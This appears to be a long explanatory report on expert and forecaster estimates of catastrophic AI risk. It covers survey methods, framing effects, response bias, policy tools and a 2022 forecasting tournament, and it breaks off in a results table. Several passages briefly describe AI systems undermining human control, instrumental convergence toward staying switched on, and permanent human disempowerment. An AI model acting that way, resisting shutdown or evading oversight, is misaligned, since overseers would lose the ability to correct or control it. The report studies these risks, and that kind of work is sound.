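# Expert opinion on catastrophic AI risk and how far policy rests on measured risk

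## What catastrophic AI risk means and how a risk is quantified

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the failure of systems on which a whole society depends. Discussion centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some AI researchers think such systems could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others find the idea implausible. Governments have begun to pass laws on the subject. Whether those laws rest on measured risk depends partly on what people are trying to measure, and the word "catastrophic" covers a very wide range of harms.

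### From fifty deaths to extinction

California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI developers enacted in September 2025, sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophic risk. It defines the term as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, use "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population. That is some 800 million people, or 16 million times California's threshold of 50.

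Grey and Segerie distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones by whether humanity could recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people, but an existential catastrophe would either end humanity or permanently cut off its prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential catastrophes into three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all lasting influence over the future. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, if people gradually handed over decisions to AI systems, lived in comfort, and found that they could not regain control.

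The boundaries of existential catastrophe remain unclear. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that philosophers could define the term by what actually happens or by how an event changes humanity's prospects as judged beforehand, and the two definitions can classify the same event differently. This choice matters less for policy than the gap in evidence between disaster and extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that because people live in scattered places and adapt, an argument that AI could cause a terrible disaster falls far short of showing that it could cause extinction.

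Most accounts describe a few main routes to harm, the first of which is misuse. A model might guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon, or help an attacker break into the software that runs hospitals and power grids. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

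Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give three conditions for this in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the chance. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that current systems were not capable enough. By July 2026, Casper and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines control as both a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning.

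Wider social breakdown is the least clearly defined route to catastrophe. Mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power or widespread false information could destabilise societies even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Probability and severity

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths gives an expected toll of 10 deaths, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths. Many people would pay more to avoid the second, because no health service could cope with it. The product does not reflect this difference between the two risks.

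People worry about very small probabilities when everyone is at stake because the expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people alive. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this calculation for an experiment that might destroy the Earth. With about 6 billion people alive, any probability above roughly 1.6 in 10 billion implies more than one expected death, and a safety review would not pass an experiment with that expected toll as harmless. The calculation leaves out all the people who would never be born.

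A usable probability needs to specify an event, a population and a date. A bare statement that there is "a 10% chance of doom" specifies none of these. It refers to P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which people often quote with no date or definition.

Risk estimates can differ several-fold depending on which event is being forecast. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by the same date. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Both figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, so quoting them as estimates of AI risk is a mistake.

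The population is the group exposed to the risk. If each of 8 billion people has a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, about 8,000 will die every year. A one-in-a-million annual chance that everyone dies together has the same expected toll, but in almost every year nobody dies. The date matters because risk accumulates over time. A steady risk of 1% a year from 2026 to 2100 gives a total risk of slightly more than 50%.

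### Ten experts, two averages

Even when a question is well posed, two correct summaries of the answers can differ widely. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and their answers, in per cent, are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 30 and 70. The median, the midpoint of the ranked list, is 2%. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 12%, six times as high.

The expert who said 70% supplies 7 of those 12 percentage points. Without that person, the mean drops to 5.6%, while the median stays at 2%. The median is therefore the safer choice for describing what a typical expert thinks, but the mean is better suited to making decisions. A minister who doesn't know which of the ten experts is right, and gives them equal weight, would estimate a 12% chance of extinction. Using the median would ignore how high the most worried experts' estimates are.

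A similar problem arises within a single calculation. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argues that the mean is misleading when a calculation combines several uncertain probabilities, each of which might be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to show the full spread of results.

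### Where the number comes from

A figure of 2% can also mean different things depending on where it came from. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists historical data, models and expert judgment as sources for a probability.

Historical data show how often a harm has occurred. If 3 in every 1,000 warehouses burned down last year, an insurer can reasonably start from that rate when estimating next year's risk, and another insurer with the same records will get the same figure. Records of this kind already exist for smaller AI harms. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents, including self-driving car crashes.

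An expert's personal probability is a degree of belief, or how strongly they expect an event. One expert may say 5%, and a colleague who has read the same papers may say 0.5% without making an arithmetic error. A good record on other questions is a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but their estimate is still a belief rather than a frequency calculated from past events.

A risk model breaks the path to harm into steps and puts a number on each. For example, if 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, 1% of them succeed, and each success kills 5,000 people, the model gives 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI assistance doubles the success rate, it adds another 1,000. Laying out the steps lets critics see which one they dispute. But if the 1% came from an expert's guess, the result is still partly a guess. Errors also multiply, so if the numbers for four steps are each three times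 too high, the result is 81 times too high.

AI catastrophes have no observed frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to take a rate. A few years without a catastrophe don't prove much either. Even if the chance were 50% a year, four years would pass without one about one time in sixteen. The systems also change from year to year, so a clean record with older models is weak evidence about newer ones. Human extinction can never have an observed frequency, because nobody would be left to record the first case.

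That leaves models and personal beliefs, and many of the numbers in the models come from those beliefs. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but argues that analysts need not reduce it to a single probability. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Part of the uncertainty about a roll is luck, which no study will remove. The rest is ignorance about the hidden sides, which turning the die over could reduce. Giving the chance only as "one in three" would hide how much of the uncertainty is ignorance.

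### Tools for deciding on a rule

Governments have several established ways of dealing with uncertain harms. Suppose that one of them is thinking of making every frontier developer test new models for help with biological weapons, at a total cost of $200 million a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

An impact assessment compares the expected effects of a government's options before it adopts a rule. For AI, the options might be doing nothing, voluntary testing and compulsory testing. The assessment may describe some effects in words rather than numbers.

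Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's costs and benefits, in money where possible. If officials expect the tests to prevent 30 deaths a year and value preventing each one at $10 million, the benefits come to $300 million a year and the rule passes. The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, the amount regulators assign to small reductions in many people's risk of death that together add up to one expected death prevented.

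Officials often can't estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent. They can instead use break-even analysis to calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the testing rule pays for itself once it lowers the yearly probability by 1 in 5,000. Officials still have to judge whether a reduction of that size is believable, but they don't need to know the initial probability.

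The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection when harm could be severe or irreversible. A government that followed it could order the tests because a route to disaster looked plausible, without estimating the odds. Stricter versions would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The usual objection is that almost any new technology could plausibly lead to disaster, and so could banning it. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar who writes about rare and extreme harms from AI, takes a position closer to the middle, keeping cost-benefit analysis but giving more weight to the worst outcomes, because conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss whatever seems improbable or hard to quantify.

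Once a government has decided to act, it must specify what triggers its rule. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards, for example when a model can guide a novice through producing a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability of a harm of a given size, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the model contributes to 1,000 deaths. Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits of this kind.

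Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle but currently too hard to check. They advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then mainly test for those capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that companies commonly use capability as a stand-in for risk. This is imperfect, because a model may be able to explain how to make a pathogen while the people who would misuse it still lack a laboratory.

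Some documents give a severity but no probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework zero for quantified risk tolerance. The framework mentions thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. California's law likewise covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of 50 deaths but sets no minimum probability.

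### Acting late and acting without measuring

Critics of government policy on AI often complain both that governments respond too late and that they respond without estimating how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or what their rules would achieve. A government can deserve one complaint without the other. It could spend five years on an excellent risk assessment and act too late because the disaster came in the fourth, or it could ban a product the morning after a frightening news story without measuring the risk.

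The two also conflict because careful assessment takes time. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, agents at the end of a two-year study could complete tasks about eleven times as long as they could at the start. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. Whether someone accepts thinner analysis or a longer wait will therefore tend to depend on whether they worry more about delay or about bad rules.

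The procedure for cost-benefit analysis can make this worse. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, explains that in the United States a federal agency first proposes a rule and a White House office then reviews the agency's analysis of it. If no agency proposes a rule, nobody works out the cost of doing nothing. Livermore argues that inaction is usually the more dangerous choice for catastrophic risks, and suggests that the same office look for neglected risks itself and compare possible responses, including new laws and research funding, before any agency has drafted a rule.

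## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In January 2024, news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. However, the question that produced the 5% figure covered more than extinction, and a slightly different question in the same survey produced 10%.

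### Who answered in October 2023

AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a trial run, researchers offered $50 replied much more often than those offered nothing, so the team offered everyone $50. It also sent several reminders. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it.

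The survey software showed each person a random selection of questions, so most questions went to only some of the respondents. For example, only 655 people answered a question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, explains that most of the other 2,000 never saw it, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The low counts have caused confusion because readers may think the others refused to answer. Because the selection was random, each smaller group should resemble the full set of respondents.

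### Four questions about the worst outcomes

In the first of two questions that covered the worst outcomes, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, a scenario called "high-level machine intelligence" in the survey. They then split 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

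Later, each person received one of three questions about extinction. The general version was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
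|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean was 9% for the overall-impact question and 16.2% for the general version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the second figure for comparison with its own survey. The journal article's main text shows the means for the control and 100-year versions only as bars on a chart. A mean three times the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, as in the imaginary panel of ten experts in the previous section.

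Grace and colleagues summarise the last column by saying that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Part of that spread makes sense, because the 100-year version covers less time than the general version and so should get lower answers, as it did.

The control version's higher median, 10% against 5%, is harder to explain, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. Since people answer in round numbers, a small shift in answers can double the median. It is 5% when 47% of answers are at 10% or above, and 10% when 51% are. Two random groups of these sizes would differ by at least those four points about one time in ten even if their members held identical views. The gap may therefore be due to chance, or mentioning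 a specific way extinction could happen may have made the danger easier to picture.

The overall-impact question had the lowest share, even though respondents were told to assume very powerful AI would exist, which should raise estimates. The question's format probably explains this. Respondents who put 10 points on "extremely bad" had to take them from four other outcomes, including an extremely good one. For the extinction questions, they gave a single number without being prompted to consider the alternatives.

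None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts included the phrase "permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity without killing everyone. It acknowledges in its FAQ that nobody can tell how respondents divided their probability between the two, and that some wrote in comments about dangers other than extinction. It is therefore too strong to say that "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction."

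Of the same respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. When asked why other people worry about future AI, 55% attributed the worry largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Two dates for the same event

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The clearest example in the survey is the question of when machines will overtake people.

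One group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and found a 50% chance that machines would reach this point for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found similar gaps of more than 60 years.

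The two questions were presented differently. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that seems very hard to automate may well have led them to give later dates, but a forecast that can shift by decades because of a few preliminary questions is not very firm.

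A second experiment changed only the form of the answer. Half the respondents named the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The estimated chance that machines could do every task reached 50% in 17 years with the first method and in 34 years with the second.

Grace and colleagues themselves conclude that when small changes in a question shift the answers this much, even the average answer is a poor guide to what will happen. Their extinction figures look steadier, staying between 5% and 10%, but all four of those questions asked for a percentage, and another format might produce much lower figures. In a Forecasting Research Institute experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000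 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

Grace doubts that AI researchers would do the same. She argues that somebody who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. She adds that researchers who have thought hard about the subject, and so have had time to compare AI with other rare dangers, give answers as high as anyone's or slightly higher. These points are reasonable, but AI Impacts did not test the question directly by trying the lightning version on its own respondents.

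### From 2016 to the missing 2024 results

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions since 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%. The date by which they expected machines to be able to do every task barely changed, from 2061 to 2060, while the date for every occupation moved later, from 2136 to 2164.

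ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast date for AI to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest, so the wider sample does not seem to explain the drop.

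The 2022 extinction figures are less reliable than the 2023 ones because only 149 people answered the general version of the question in 2022, and only 162 answered the control version.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". Its latest published figures, from October 2023, are therefore about three years old and do not reflect researchers' experience with models released since.

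Other teams have asked similar questions and found less concern, or concern of a different kind. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers whose median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 specialists in language technology, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" has no agreed numerical value, so the 36% can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

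### Leading questions and interested funders

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 invitation after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which some researchers doubt. With that assumption, he said, almost any answer could support an alarming story.

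His objection about the assumption applies only to the overall-impact question. The three extinction questions do not include that assumption, so a respondent who thought powerful AI impossible could have answered 0%. The overall-impact question also produced the lowest share of worried answers. If the assumption inflated that share, some other feature of the question more than offset the effect.

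Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't say how extinction would happen. Even the question about loss of control, which named a general cause, didn't say which systems would escape control, what they would do, or how people would die. The survey did not ask respondents to justify their numbers, so someone who answered 5% might have had a detailed scenario in mind or none. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done anything like a careful risk analysis.

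In her published reply, Grace defends a more modest use of the results. She writes that the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She calls the forecasts rough estimates, and thinks the proper response is usually urgent, more dedicated analysis of the issues rather than action based on the exact figures. She also says the team checked the wording by testing questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered. Half the respondents also considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

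The other complaint is about who funded the research. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and Scientific American reports earlier support from Effective Altruism Funds. Critics connect these funders with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, told the magazine that some people in AI resent the movement's influence over the field's agenda.

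Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder. Much of the money also went to respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend around $100,000 on reducing bias only to be beholden to a funder who wanted it. Funders can still shape research by choosing which questions to pay for, and a foundation worried about extinction will tend to pay for questions about extinction. That is a reason to ask why this survey exists and a similar one on, say, labour rights does not. It is less of a reason to distrust the answers, especially as AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data for anyone to reanalyse.

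### The 85% who did not reply

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. With a 15% response rate, this bias could be very large. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have put the risk below 10%, the share giving at least 10% on the general version would drop from 47% to 7%. If all of them would have given 10% or more, it would rise to 92%.

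Among respondents, 47% put the risk at 10% or more, but these researchers may have been more likely to reply than their colleagues. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be about 31%, which is still a large minority of the field.

AI Impacts checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents, using public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation and that such surveys tend to attract junior people with fewer emails to answer. The citation data support her point about seniority, although Grace and colleagues found that seniority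 made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

Opinions matter more than job titles in judging response bias, but the team could observe opinions only among people who replied. About a tenth of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Grace then excluded everyone who had given the subject even moderate thought. The rest, who had discussed it a few times at most, also had a median of 5%, so the headline figure does not depend on large numbers of activists having replied.

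This check removes people who took the survey because they were worried, but it cannot account for those who stayed away because they found the subject silly, and there is less evidence about them. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given less than 10%, the 47% would fall to 40%. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey why, and 12 replied. Two gave reasons connected with their views, including a fear that such surveys draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

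### Asking an open question

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) argue against asking researchers for probabilities. They say that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for a number hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In June and July 2024, they instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

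A researcher sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and job losses at 7.1%. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, or about 126.

O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and it describes researchers' concerns well. Most researchers are not preoccupied with rogue AI. In the same survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them.

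The share of answers counted as existential risk depends on how the coders defined their categories. Worries about aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control formed a separate category, with 4.0% of answers, and the loss of human agency another, with 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since some answers may have fallen into more than one category. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. "Malicious use" is also a broad category that could cover a forged video or an engineered virus, and Karanam notes that few respondents said which uses they meant.

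A low rate of mention also does not show that researchers think extinction improbable. The question allowed only one worry, and people differ in how they weigh likelihood, severity, nearness and how much they feel they can do about it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is certain that AI is already spreading false information could sensibly write "misinformation". A colleague who puts extinction at one in a thousand might write "extinction", because nothing else would be as bad. The UCL survey would count the second as worried about existential risk but not the first, whose estimate is 50 times higher.

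The AI Impacts data show this pattern. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion. These respondents came from the same sample whose median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5% or 10%. If AI Impacts had asked them UCL's question, few would probably have mentioned extinction. The two surveys are compatible because how much people worry about an outcome can differ from how likely they think it is.

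Respondents' beliefs about the technology had some effect on what they wrote. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey did not define, is inevitable. About 5% of them mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable. The second group was far more likely to complain about hype.

The UCL survey is larger than the AI Impacts survey, but a smaller share of the people it invited took part. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations to people with papers on a public preprint repository and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who opened the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis uses the 4,260 of those who had ticked a consent box. That is about 4% of the people invited, compared with 15% for AI Impacts.

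A lower response rate doesn't prove that the answers are biased, but it leaves more room for bias, and the UCL article reports no comparison between people who replied and people who did not. The article acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. The direction of any error is unknown, because the researchers most likely to reply may have been those irritated by talk of extinction or those most worried about it. The sample is also broader than that of AI Impacts, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so some of the difference between the surveys may come from asking different people.

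### Does knowledge raise concern?

AI researchers may disagree so widely because some know more than others about the case for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined this possibility by surveying 111 people with experience in machine learning. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from mainstream machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk.

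Many respondents were unfamiliar with ideas from AI safety research. One example is instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because they help it achieve that goal. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of the theory or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says only 21% "had heard of" it, which understates how many recognised the term.) The broader problem of aligning AI with human values was better known, though 33% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

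Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. That correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

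Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not having read the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The causation could equally run the other way, with worried people choosing to read about safety and dismissive people seeing no reason to.

A good part of the weak correlation could also come from about ten safety researchers in the sample of 111, whose views were far from everyone else's. Field reached most of them through a fellowship in AI safety. They know the vocabulary from their work, and presumably many chose that work because they were worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Recalculating the correlation without them would show how much of it remains.

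Field ran a small experiment that can help separate the two explanations. Participants each read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This counts a little against the idea that knowledge raises concern. However, only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 per text, and five minutes of reading can't teach someone much about a field.

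Kestin and Soares found a clearer shift after a longer exposure, an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke and then took questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. The audience answered a version of AI Impacts' general question before and after the event, and 89 people completed both surveys. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their average rose by 12 percentage points. Two of ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

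So an hour with a persuasive advocate can raise concern among newcomers, at least immediately afterwards. It is unclear whether they learned something or were simply persuaded, because no comparable audience heard a sceptic make the opposite case. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who later co-wrote the study. The survey taken before the talk is more relevant to Field's question. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the experts among them were not measurably more worried than the newcomers. That is what one would expect if interest and concern lead people to the literature, although a sample of 89 could easily miss a weak effect.

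Both processes probably operate, but the available data don't show how much each contributes. The data give little support to the view that the sceptics are uninformed. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated. At least a fifth of the sample therefore held both opinions, which is a coherent position for someone who has considered the arguments.

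### When the sample is chosen for its views

The Harvard audience also shows how strongly the choice of respondents can affect a result. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the median among AI Impacts' researchers. The question told the audience to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates, but the main reason for the difference is surely that people who accept the premise of such a talk are more likely to attend.

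In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked the AI safety leaders attending for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the typical answer in the AI Impacts survey. In 2022, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

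These leaders know the arguments better than almost anyone, and their estimates might be right. But people become leaders in AI safety largely because they think the danger is serious. Someone who studied the arguments and put the risk at one in 10,000 would probably have chosen other work and not been invited. The organisers themselves warned that the sample was likely to lean towards people already convinced. The question also left the cause of extinction open, and respondents disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One did not count a future in which AI systems ran the world according to human values, while another wondered how far most people control their own lives today. Quoting the 25% as what "experts" think of AI risk would hide both how the respondents were selected and how differently they read the question.

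Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November 2026, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. We found no original publication of the survey and could not establish who ran it, how many people answered, how the organisers chose them or what the questions said.

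In October 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Somewhat slower or much slower progress was the choice of 35%, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% something faster. A rise from 35% to the newer result of more than half would be a large change of mind in three years, but the difference could also come from a question that offered different options, or from a sample of people who already wanted a pause.

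## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Participants in a forecasting tournament spend weeks on the questions, defend their answers to one another and earn more if they forecast well. AI Impacts, by contrast, paid researchers a flat fee however much thought they gave its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 to compare experts' and superforecasters' views on threats to humanity, and to see whether either group could persuade the other. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI, and months of discussion barely changed that.

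### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers. According to the institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run for a US intelligence research agency.

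In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers looked for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four rounds in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts independently. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third round, the organisers merged the superforecaster and expert teams. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

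Participants also had to explain their numbers, and together they wrote more than 5 million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes. This gave participants a reason to write arguments that people who disagreed with them would find helpful.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines, so the results are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

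### An eightfold gap

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

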